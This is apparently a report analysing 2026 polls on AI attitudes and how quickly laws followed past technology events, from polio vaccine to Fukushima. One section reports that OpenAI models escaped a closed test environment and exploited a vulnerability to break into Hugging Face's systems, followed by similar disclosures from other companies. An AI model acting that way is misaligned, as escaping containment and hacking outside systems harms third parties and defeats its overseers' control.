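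In Gallup's series with Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. It rose to 39% in May 2026, when 9% thought AI did more good than harm. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) starts its account in 2025 and describes the end of a honeymoon, but the 2026 figure is close to that of 2023, ChatGPT's first full year.

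Wilkins connects the rise to knowledge, since 70% of Gallup's respondents called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up 6 points from 2024. But both national averages could also have risen if the people who learned more became fonder of AI while others grew more hostile. Gallup would need to question the same people twice to find out whether that happened.

Worry about jobs is the most likely reason attitudes to AI have recently worsened. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next two decades, and 5% expected it to increase them. For the first time, more than half of people under 30, the group most likely to be looking for a first job, were more concerned than excited about AI.

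### The break-ins disclosed from July 2026

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that the break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing the abilities of two of its models in a supposedly closed environment. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test*, reports that the models exploited a software vulnerability. Neither company noticed at first. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), OpenAI disclosed the episode on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident", and within two days some people were describing it as a warning shot. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and more disclosures followed that autumn.

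Quinnipiac University asked Americans before and after these disclosures whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 53% and 34% for September. The first poll covered 1,397 adults. If the second was about the same size, the margin of error for the change is 3.7 points even before allowing for weighting, so a 2-point fall is too small to show that opinion changed. People may have been thinking of their own jobs and phones when they answered, and an agent that breaks into a software company would not obviously make their daily lives worse.

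The Reuters/Ipsos poll asks about AI's impact on society, which is closer to the point. The share who called it negative was 36% in August and 39% in September, its highest level since the question began in March, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll had the same number, the margin of error for the change is:

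1.96 × √[ (0.36 × 0.64)/1,277 + (0.39 × 0.61)/1,277 ] = 0.0375, or a little under 4 points

The 3-point rise is within that range, so the "new high" may be due to chance. A chance high becomes more likely as a pollster adds readings, because some month has to be the highest even in a series of monthly polls with no trend.

A more basic problem is that both polls came after 21 July, so neither provides a baseline for measuring the effect of the break-ins. The rise from August to September reflects whatever happened in between, including an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the dangers of AI and calls from the companies themselves for slower development. A proper baseline would be Reuters/Ipsos's readings from March to early July. None of those can have been above 39%, since September's was the highest, but the increase from them to September could be any size, including zero.

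No known poll detected a jump after the break-ins, and Quinnipiac's result makes a large one unlikely. None of the polls found a change like the 25-point fall in the Harris lead after Three Mile Island. One reason may be that few people heard about the break-ins, as Engagious's focus groups suggested. By contrast, 69% of respondents to a September Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news about AI companies asking for a slowdown. Many people were also already worried. In late June, Pew had found that 52% were more concerned than excited, and a break-in could only confirm what they thought.

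### Questions first put in the autumn

Several pollsters asked new questions after the disclosures, and journalists have quoted the answers as evidence of alarm. The answers measure how alarmed people were, but not what caused the alarm or whether it had grown.

Poll answers are most consistent on the pace of development. In the Associated Press and NORC's October poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, and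 that most worried that models would act on their own to harm people. Support for going slower therefore ranges from 55% to 77%. Most of that range probably comes from the answer choices, since nearly a third of Reuters/Ipsos's respondents took neither side and Quinnipiac's had two cautious options.

Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% thought the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed, so support has little room to rise after the next incident.

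Poll figures on human extinction depend heavily on how strong an answer the pollster counts. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. A few weeks later, 33% called extinction a "high risk" in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but dreadful would be counted in the first figure but not the second. Roser reasonably describes the 73% as people who believe there is a risk, but that description covers both faint worry and firm expectation. Asked to choose, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves.

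The ABC poll contains one hint that the break-ins registered with the public. More people rated AI hacking into secure computer systems as a high risk (73%) than any other risk, including the loss of many jobs (65%). OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed this kind of hacking, and job losses usually rank first. But as far as is known, Ipsos had not asked people about the same list in the spring, and people can easily believe that AI hacking is a danger whether or not an AI has just done it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, mentioned *Terminator* but said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

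The salience of AI may have risen more than opposition to it. Quinnipiac headlined its March release with Americans using AI more and liking it less, and its September release with human survival. Pollsters write questions about what people are discussing, so a change in their questions is weak evidence that the public's priorities changed. Asking people in both June and October how important AI was to their vote would have given better evidence, but no known pollster did this.

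### How much the middle answer matters

Five polls from 2026 give very different impressions of how many Americans dislike AI.

| Poll | Question | Negative | Positive | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Impact on society | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| Quinnipiac, September | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% | 34% | 13% |
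| ABC, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |

Differences in the answer options explain most of the 18-point gap between Gallup's 39% in May and ABC's 57% in October, so the two figures don't show a collapse of that size in the months when the break-ins became public. About a tenth of people were positive in polls that let them choose a middle answer or easily decline to take a side, compared with a third or more in polls that made them choose. The negative share varied much less, which suggests that many people in the middle are mildly favourable and that the minority who strongly dislike AI say so whatever the format. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

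In the same poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but respondents were almost evenly split on its effect on them personally, with 50% calling it good and 49% bad. Millions of Americans apparently use AI, benefit from it and wish there were less of it. This helps to explain how use and concern have risen together. Employers, schools and search engines have brought AI to people who didn't ask for it, and workers can find a tool useful while fearing for their jobs.

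### Democrats overtake Republicans

When Pew began its series in 2021, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. By June 2026, Roser reports, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The break-ins can't have caused this change, because the survey ended more than three weeks before they were first disclosed.

Later polls found larger gaps between Democrats and Republicans. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans thought the risk of extinction was high. The gap may have widened over the summer, but the three organisations asked different questions, and Pew offered a middle answer, which would shrink any difference between the parties.

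President Trump is the most obvious influence. He has opposed slowing AI down, saying that China would gain, and has called warnings about it a "hoax". Partisans often take their cue from a president, and the ABC poll was conducted less than two weeks after he appeared outside the White House with the heads of Meta, Nvidia and other technology companies. But party loyalty is only part of the explanation. Half of Republicans wanted slower development despite his position, and 67% of all adults disapproved of his handling of AI. The parties differed by 34 points on Covid-19 vaccination before anyone had received a dose, and they do not yet differ by that much on any of these AI questions.

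Younger people were also more negative about AI in the ABC poll, with 65% of those under 30 calling it bad for society, compared with 53% of those over 40.

### Votes on data centres

The clearest shift in opinion during 2026 was against data centres. According to a Politico survey that Wilkins cites, the share of Americans who would oppose a data centre within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 41% in July, while support fell by 13 points. Politico published the result on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the change was not a reaction to rogue agents. In October, about two-thirds of the ABC poll's respondents opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, and more opposed them in their own communities.

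On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B reported the same month that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents there and elsewhere complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

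These votes are a form of behaviour, and they match the polls more closely than vaccination records or organ donation did. Voting is more like answering a survey than getting an injection is, because it takes little effort and other people bear most of the cost of a cancelled project. The 41 places were not typical, though, because votes were held where a company had proposed to build or opponents had organised. People elsewhere may care less.

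The results also don't measure attitudes to AI alone, since people object to many large buildings near their homes, including nuclear plants. When Maine's voters kept their reactor in 1980, it already supplied their electricity and paid local wages. A proposed data centre provides no such benefits yet, and its electricity demand may raise the bills of people who never use a chatbot.

### Other countries

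Americans were among the most worried about AI in Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries. Half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of about a third across all the countries and 16% in South Korea. Many South Koreans have taken up ChatGPT, so growing use can come without the high concern seen in the United States. But a single survey can't show whether South Koreans became less worried as they used AI or were never very worried.

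In November 2026, 73% of Britons were uneasy about the idea of driverless cars, the highest share of any country in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. Their greatest fear was job losses, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026). Similarly, 71% of Americans told Pew in February that they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Very few people in either country had ridden in one. In San Francisco, where many people have, the most common reason supporters gave in 2025 was that the cars drive more safely than people do.

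## The record of laws: how soon rules followed the event

Voters could restrict data centres directly in November 2026, but the public gets no such vote on most technologies. A shift in opinion then has legal force only if a legislature or agency acts on it. Governments reacted to the births, accidents and operations in the earlier sections at very different speeds. American officials tightened the rules for polio vaccine within about two weeks of the Cutter recall, while Britain took twelve years to pass a law on IVF.

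### Windows, cycles and the dilemma of control

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon proposed that a new policy needs three things at the same moment: a problem that people notice, a workable proposal, and politicians with a reason to act. These usually develop separately. A *policy window* is the short period in which they come together, and a *regulatory window* is a policy window in which the proposal is a new rule. An accident, a new government or a change in the national mood can open one. According to a summary in Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window closes when the crisis passes, when the problem seems fixed, when people decide that nothing will happen, or when no single proposal wins out.

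Legislators' attention usually moves on before anyone can draft a good law from scratch, so the proposal has to exist before the event. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues) treats this as a condition of success for "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. The proposal may have little to do with the event. In one of the book's examples, George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the mood after the September 11 attacks to argue for invading Iraq.

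Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed its meaning. For Birkland, a focusing event is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm may follow, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Louise Brown's birth doesn't fit this definition because a healthy baby is not a harm, yet it led several governments to consider new laws. Culpepper and colleagues object that the definition also excludes financial crises, which hurt people everywhere and which bankers may foresee. They count corporate scandals as focusing events too.

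The economist Anthony Downs described how attention fades in his *issue-attention cycle* of 1972, which has five stages: few people notice a problem, an alarming discovery makes them eager to solve it, they learn what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and the issue drops into the background. Downs didn't make clear whether governments act before or after people learn the cost. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) pointed out that the timing matters a great deal, because an agency created during the enthusiasm will outlast it.

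The study tested this idea using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had one clear peak decade. The 1970s accounted for 67% of the activity on the environment and 54% of the activity on energy. In the areas where a comparison was possible, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. Peaks came during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. The data are grouped by decade, so they can't show whether a rule took three months or three years, and they track organisations rather than rules. Still, the study is good evidence that public attention has effects on government that last after it fades.

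The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that in the early stages of a technology, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling criticize later writers for quoting this dilemma but ignoring his remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small installations to a few huge ones.

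If Collingridge is right, a demonstration reveals a technology's harm when companies, workers and customers already depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests this against some forty years of regulation and finds that the problem is real but seldom prevents effective control. Rules on car exhaust, for instance, came after millions of polluting cars were on the road, but then caught up. The article even counts nuclear power, Collingridge's main example, as a regulatory success, because the danger is concentrated in a small number of plants with competent operators.

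Rules have occasionally come first. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another, and a conference at Asilomar in California the next year led to federal safety guidelines, well before anyone sold a product made this way. Control was easy at that stage because most of the researchers relied on government grants. James Watson, who had joined the call for the pause, later regretted it because he thought it alarmed people about dangers that did not exist. Issues in Science and Technology argues instead that the pause built trust and kept federal money flowing, but cites no poll to show it.

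### How long it took

The lag in this table runs from the event to the first binding rule. For Cutter it runs from the recall.

| Event | First official response | Binding rule | Lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter polio vaccine, April 1955 | Recall, 27 April 1955 | Revised safety standards, 13 May 1955 | 16 days | Restrictive |
| First heart transplant, December 1967 | US Senate hearings, March 1968 | State donation laws, nearly everywhere by 1971; first state brain-death law, 1970 | Up to 4 years | Enabling |
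| Louise Brown's birth, July 1978 (US) | Ethics Advisory Board report, May 1979 | None; an older rule blocked research funding until 1993 | No new rule for 15 years | Restrictive by default |
| Louise Brown's birth, July 1978 (Britain) | Warnock committee, 1982; report, 1984 | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, November 1990 | 12 years | Enabling, with limits |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Kemeny Commission, April 1979 | Emergency-planning rules, August 1980 | 17 months | Restrictive |
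| Modified soya reaches Europe, late 1996 | Austrian ban on a modified maize, February 1997; EU approvals stop, October 1998 | Labelling and traceability rules, September 2003 | Nearly 7 years | Restrictive at first, then enabling |
| Fukushima, March 2011 (Germany) | Oldest reactors suspended, 14 March 2011 | Phase-out law, passed 30 June 2011 | 111 days | Restrictive |

These lags depend on the choice of rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered changes at plants of the Three Mile Island design within weeks of the accident, and counting those orders would shorten that lag from 17 months to less than two. The table also leaves out accidents that no rule followed, because people tend to forget them.

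Rules restricting a new technology mostly came sooner than rules permitting it. Officials can often stop an activity with existing powers, but permitting one usually requires a legislature to decide who may do it and on what conditions.

### An agency that could act

The quickest response in the table, in 1955, needed no new law. Congress had given the government power to license vaccines in 1902, after contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St Louis, so officials could already refuse to release any batch that did not meet the new standards. They had not used this power very carefully. In *A lasting legacy of science (Part 2/2)* (Thompson, 2014), the historian David Oshinsky describes regulators at the time of the Salk trial as boosters more than sceptics. After the Cutter incident, the government tightened its checks on manufacturers, and that summer it turned its small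 vaccine laboratory into a separate division of the National Institutes of Health.

Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October that the main problems were with people and organisations rather than equipment. Carter did not follow its advice to replace the nuclear regulator's five commissioners with a single administrator. But the regulator could change the conditions of every reactor's licence by itself, and it did so for operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. It also stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year.

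Agency rules help to reconcile two accounts of the Three Mile Island accident's effect. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that the public successfully demanded more regulation. The publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes the results as less concrete than those of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, because politicians had already taken sides on nuclear power. The spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over who should pay for cleaning up oil. But the oil law and the main nuclear emergency rules each arrived about 17 months after the event. An agency can write rules on a subject even when Congress is deadlocked over it, so the number of new statutes understates what Three Mile Island changed.

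### A draft in the drawer

Germany was able to pass a law abandoning nuclear power within 111 days of the Fukushima accident because it had already decided on a phase-out once. A 2002 law, passed under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, limited how much longer each reactor could run. Angela Merkel's government extended those limits in late 2010, and the 2011 law broadly restored the earlier timetable, with fixed closing dates up to 2022. The constitutional court ruled in 2016 that some of the companies deserved compensation, and the government agreed in 2021 to pay about €2.4 billion. Collingridge had this sort of cost in mind, though it did not stop the law.

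A national body of American lawyers that drafts model laws for the states had been working on organ donation since 1965, before the first heart transplant in Cape Town. It approved its text in July 1968, less than eight months after the operation. The model law made a signed card legally sufficient for donation, though hospitals kept asking families for consent. A Harvard committee published criteria for brain death that August. Its chairman, Henry Beecher, had been pressing for such a review before the transplant.

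Senator Walter Mondale's proposal for a presidential commission on medical research had no such preparation and met strong opposition. At hearings that Time reported on in March 1968, Christiaan Barnard told the senators that a commission would insult American doctors and leave them years behind him. The surgeon Owen Wangensteen, who had taught Barnard, argued that committees already had to approve new surgery in federally funded research. Some leading cardiologists wanted a moratorium on heart transplants of at least three months, and Barnard said he would ignore it. The National Academy of Sciences issued guidelines, but Barnard and the two American teams already met them, so the guidelines restrained no one who had started.

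Congress did not create a commission like the one Mondale had proposed until 1974, two years after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated. His idea needed this second scandal, which was unrelated to heart transplants, to become law. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as writing that people who miss a window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

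The Facebook scandal shows how much an existing draft can help lawmakers respond quickly. Culpepper and colleagues list California's privacy law among the scandal's results. The law passed in June 2018, about three months after the story broke, but campaigners had written a privacy measure for the ballot the year before, and legislators acted partly to keep that measure off the ballot.

### Groups that wanted a law and groups that wanted none

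American opponents of IVF could keep federal money out of IVF research by waiting. A 1975 regulation barred such funding unless an ethics board had reviewed the research. The Ethics Advisory Board concluded in May 1979 that IVF research could be ethically acceptable, but no health secretary acted on its report, and the board ran out of money in 1980. Without a board to review it, the research could not receive federal grants. Congress removed the review requirement in 1993 and then, from 1996, barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. Private clinics didn't need grants, so they multiplied without the research or supervision that federal money would have brought.

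No clinical demonstration could have settled the argument. Richard McCormick, a theologian on the board, had written with the physician André Hellegers that about 200 embryos had been lost before Louise Brown's birth, and that early life should normally get the benefit of the doubt where people are unsure of its status. A healthy baby could ease the fear of deformity that worried many American women in 1978, but not McCormick's concern about the embryos.

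Britain also debated embryo research, and for longer than either supporters or opponents wanted. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, and in 1984 it recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on research with embryos. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill to ban embryo research, which failed only because the bill's supporters ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists and patients then organised a campaign for the research. In April 1990, days after doctors announced pregnancies in which they had screened embryos for inherited disease, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow it. A law passed in 1985 might well have been a ban, so the delay helped supporters of the research. Victoria, the Australian state with the country's first IVF birth, had legislated in 1984.

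European governments halted approvals of GM crops without passing a law. Approvals needed the support of enough member states, so a minority could hold them up. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would do so until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the European Parliament ratified a revised directive in February 2001 that was meant to end the halt, but France and five other countries immediately asked for the halt to continue. The EU passed the rules they wanted in 2003, and approvals resumed in 2004. This halt may have ended sooner than the American one on IVF funding because lawmakers could meet a demand for labels.

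An identifiable culprit seems to matter least. Cutter was one, and after Three Mile Island consistent majorities accused the operator, Metropolitan Edison, of hiding the danger, according to Resources. But Germany acted after Fukushima although no German company had done anything wrong there, and Europe's halt to GM approvals did not depend on finding a guilty party. Blame may affect who pays or which institution changes. When Britons blamed their government for mad cow disease, it moved responsibility for food safety from the agriculture ministry to a new Food Standards Agency that made its decisions in public.

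### Did opinion lead, follow or not matter?

Europe's halt to GM approvals is the clearest case of governments acting in line with opinion. Austria, which banned a modified maize in 1997, had the lowest support for GM food of the countries compared earlier. Over a million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in April 1997. Denmark, France and Greece were among the five governments of June 1999, and all three countries had below-average support for the EU. Spain, where support was highest, kept growing modified maize. The governments could also have been responding to campaigners or farmers, but their positions matched the ranking of countries by public support fairly well.

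In Germany, a majority already wanted a complete phase-out of nuclear power in August 2010, months before parliament extended the reactors' operating lives. The government resisted a phase-out until the Fukushima accident. The accident raised public support by 9 points, which is small compared with the change in policy. Its timing mattered more, because it came two weeks before an election in Baden-Württemberg, a state with several reactors, where the Greens won the premiership for the first time in any German state.

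After Three Mile Island, the public stayed divided on new plants, and a large majority favoured a temporary halt until the safety questions were answered. The regulator's pause in licensing matched that wish, but the detailed rules followed the findings of engineers and investigators. The rules covered matters such as control-room design, on which nobody had polled Americans. They also outlasted public concern, as Peters and Hogwood would expect.

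Opinion seems to have mattered little to the other rules. The new vaccine standards came out before any pollster could have measured the reaction to the Cutter incident. Lawyers and doctors started the work on organ donation laws, although most Americans' willingness to donate made the laws safe to pass. Polls on IVF found that Americans favoured the procedure but were inclined to oppose federal money for research. The funding ban was therefore consistent with public opinion, but a law against clinics would not have been.

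Culpepper and colleagues suggest a reason why majorities so often don't get the rules they favour. If supporters don't care much about a rule, a politician gains little by passing it and still offends its opponents. An event can therefore change the law by making people care more about an issue, even if nobody changes their mind. The German case fits this reading, because millions of people already held the opinion and the accident led them to vote on it.

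### AI: the first round of rules, 2023 to 2025

ChatGPT was a successful demonstration, and governments still responded with restrictions. China published binding rules for public chatbots in July 2023, less than eight months after the release. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, which he could do without Congress because the order was not a law passed by the legislature.

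The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021 with particular uses of AI in mind, such as hiring and policing. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models after chatbots became famous. If they had started the Act only after ChatGPT's release, it would surely have taken longer than twenty months, since the original proposal took more than three years to come into force.

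### AI: after the break-ins of July 2026

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, used its existing powers. It opened an investigation in the summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

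Like the vaccine regulator of 1955, the FTC did not have to wait for Congress. But it has no equivalent of a batch test. Officials in 1955 could set a limit on live virus and withhold any lot that exceeded it. The FTC can punish a company for misleading its customers, which may have nothing to do with whether an agent could escape from a test.

Members of Congress had drafted AI legislation before the incidents. On 4 June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a framework that would write existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, already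 had a number, H.R. 9925, by 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), so its drafting had almost certainly begun before the disclosure.

By mid-September, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The number of bills may be part of the difficulty, because a proposal has to be chosen over its rivals to become law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes this step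 from getting onto the agenda, and Kingdon thought that a policy window can close because no single alternative emerges.

The House passed a bill on data centres on 16 September, eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. It would make state regulators consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. Public opinion had moved more clearly on data centres than on any other AI issue that year, and the shift began before the break-ins.

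Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the most far-reaching bill. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' ‘Superintelligence’ Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that its terms would cover existing systems. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In an early December speech, Sanders called AI a national emergency and again urged a pause, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

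The bill had not become law by then, and it goes further than most Americans wanted, since more of them favoured slowing development than stopping it. It could still matter after an accident, as Germany's old phase-out law did, because the text would already be written. The narrower version is probably easier to pass but harder to enforce, because an official would have to judge whether AI is helping engineers or doing their work.

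American states had acted before the incidents. California passed a law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar one that December. California's definition of an incident mostly covers death, injury or a sharp rise in the risk of catastrophe, so a break-in during a test may not count if it hurt nobody. The three-year override in the June draft would put laws like these at risk, so a federal statute passed in response to the summer's incidents could leave developers with fewer duties than they had in June.

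Elsewhere, governments mostly continued with what they had planned:

- **European Union.** The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. The date had been in the AI Act since 2024. Developers of the most powerful models already had to report serious incidents. On the other hand, the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses.
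- **United Kingdom.** The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies and can't order them to change anything. Its testers reported one of the year's incidents themselves, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). No British statute on advanced models is known to have followed.
- **China.** The economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a ‘safety valve’* (2026). That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Neither is a law, though China's chatbot rules of 2023 show how quickly one can follow.

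No federal law on the safety of advanced AI had passed by early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure. That is not slow compared with the earlier cases. Germany had finished legislating by this point in 2011, but it was reviving an old law, and the main rules after Three Mile Island were still a year away. The United States has no AI regulator like the one that could amend reactor licences while Congress argued. *Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies risks from diffuse and weakly defined capabilities as hard to manage, and AI belongs to that group. The break-ins look more manageable, because they came from tests at a handful of companies, and risks that arise in research have been among the easier ones to control.

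The other obstacle is low salience. Most Americans support independent safety standards, but AI was rarely the main issue in the November midterms, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, and technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. Klaassen and colleagues think the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Kingdon counted a change of government among the events that open a policy window. But the president, who can veto any bill, is still in office and opposes slowing AI down.

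## Using the past cases to forecast opinion on AI

What the new Congress does about AI will depend partly on how the public reacts to the next incident, and nobody can poll people about an event that hasn't happened. Forecasters often deal with this problem by *reference-class forecasting*. They choose similar past cases (the reference class), work out the typical outcome, and adjust it for what is different this time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this taking the "outside view", in which a forecaster starts from what happened in other cases instead of from a plausible story about this one.

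### How the choice of class changes the answer

Suppose half the public favours some use of AI today. Approval of IVF in Australia rose 9 points in twenty years, or about 4.5 points a decade. Support for GM food in the European Union fell 24 points in fourteen years, or about 17 points a decade. A forecaster who thinks this use of AI is like IVF would predict about 55% support in ten years, and one who thinks it is like GM food would predict 33%. Part of the European fall probably came from a change in the wording of the survey question, but support was already falling by 13 points a decade up to 2002, before that change.

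The other cases also support conflicting forecasts. Vaccines suggest that people accept a useful product even after an accident, since almost 90% of Americans under 20 had received a polio shot six years after the Cutter recall. Nuclear power suggests that doubt takes decades to fade. Forecasters can easily choose the cases that support what they already expected, as Bailey did by choosing only successes.

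### Matching AI uses to past cases

A less arbitrary method is to list features that might explain why opinion went one way or the other, then match each use of AI to the past case that shares the most features with it. The entries in this table are rough judgements, especially for trust, which pollsters seldom measured at the time.

| Technology | Who visibly gains | Choice over exposure | Who bears the harm | Trust in the operator | Organised opposition |
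|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | Couples who have a baby | Yes | Patients; embryos, to opponents | Fairly high | Mainly religious |
| Polio vaccine | Vaccinated children | Mostly | Children and relatives | High, briefly shaken | Little |
| Heart transplants | Patients | Yes | Patients | Mixed | Strong in Japan |
| Nuclear power | Nobody in particular | Little | Neighbours | Low after 1979 | Strong |
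| GM food | Farmers | Little without labels | Shoppers, if anyone | Low in Europe | Strong in Europe |
| AI medical tools | Patients | Often little | Patients | Higher for doctors than for AI companies | Little |
| Chatbots | Users | Partial | Users, workers | Low | Growing |
| Robotaxis | Passengers | Passengers only | Passengers, pedestrians, drivers | Varies by city | Some, over jobs |
| Data centres | Distant companies | None for neighbours | Neighbours | Low | Strong and local |
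| Autonomous agents | Companies that use them | None for outsiders | Outsiders | Low | Small but growing |

Medical AI tools seem most similar to heart transplants, or to the genetically modified medicines that Europeans kept supporting as they turned against GM food. Approval will probably grow as long as a doctor stays in charge. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 81% of Americans wanted AI and a human to read medical scans together, while 3% wanted AI alone. Most wanted a human involved even if the AI were more accurate. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 59% objected to AI giving definitive diagnoses or treatment plans.

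Robotaxis resemble IVF for passengers, who choose the ride and benefit from it, but nuclear power for pedestrians, who do neither. Support in San Francisco rose 23 points in two years, which suggests that the public can come to see robotaxis as passengers do. Data centres are most like nuclear plants, so past cases suggest lasting opposition from neighbours. Autonomous agents are most like GM food, because the benefit goes to somebody else and outsiders can't opt out. That could change if many people get agents that run errands for them.

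Chatbots fit none of the past cases well. Users can see the benefit, but many people fear for their jobs, and none of the older technologies threatened the jobs of a large share of poll respondents. Power looms threatened many jobs long before opinion polls existed. Trust is also low. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

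The table can't show which feature matters most. IVF and the polio vaccine have nearly all the favourable features, and nuclear power and GM food have almost none, so any of the five features could explain the difference in opinion. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and the five past cases cover at most five of them. The list may also be incomplete, since Europeans' answers about the two modified apples suggest that it should include whether a technology seems unnatural.

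### A forecast for a contained accident

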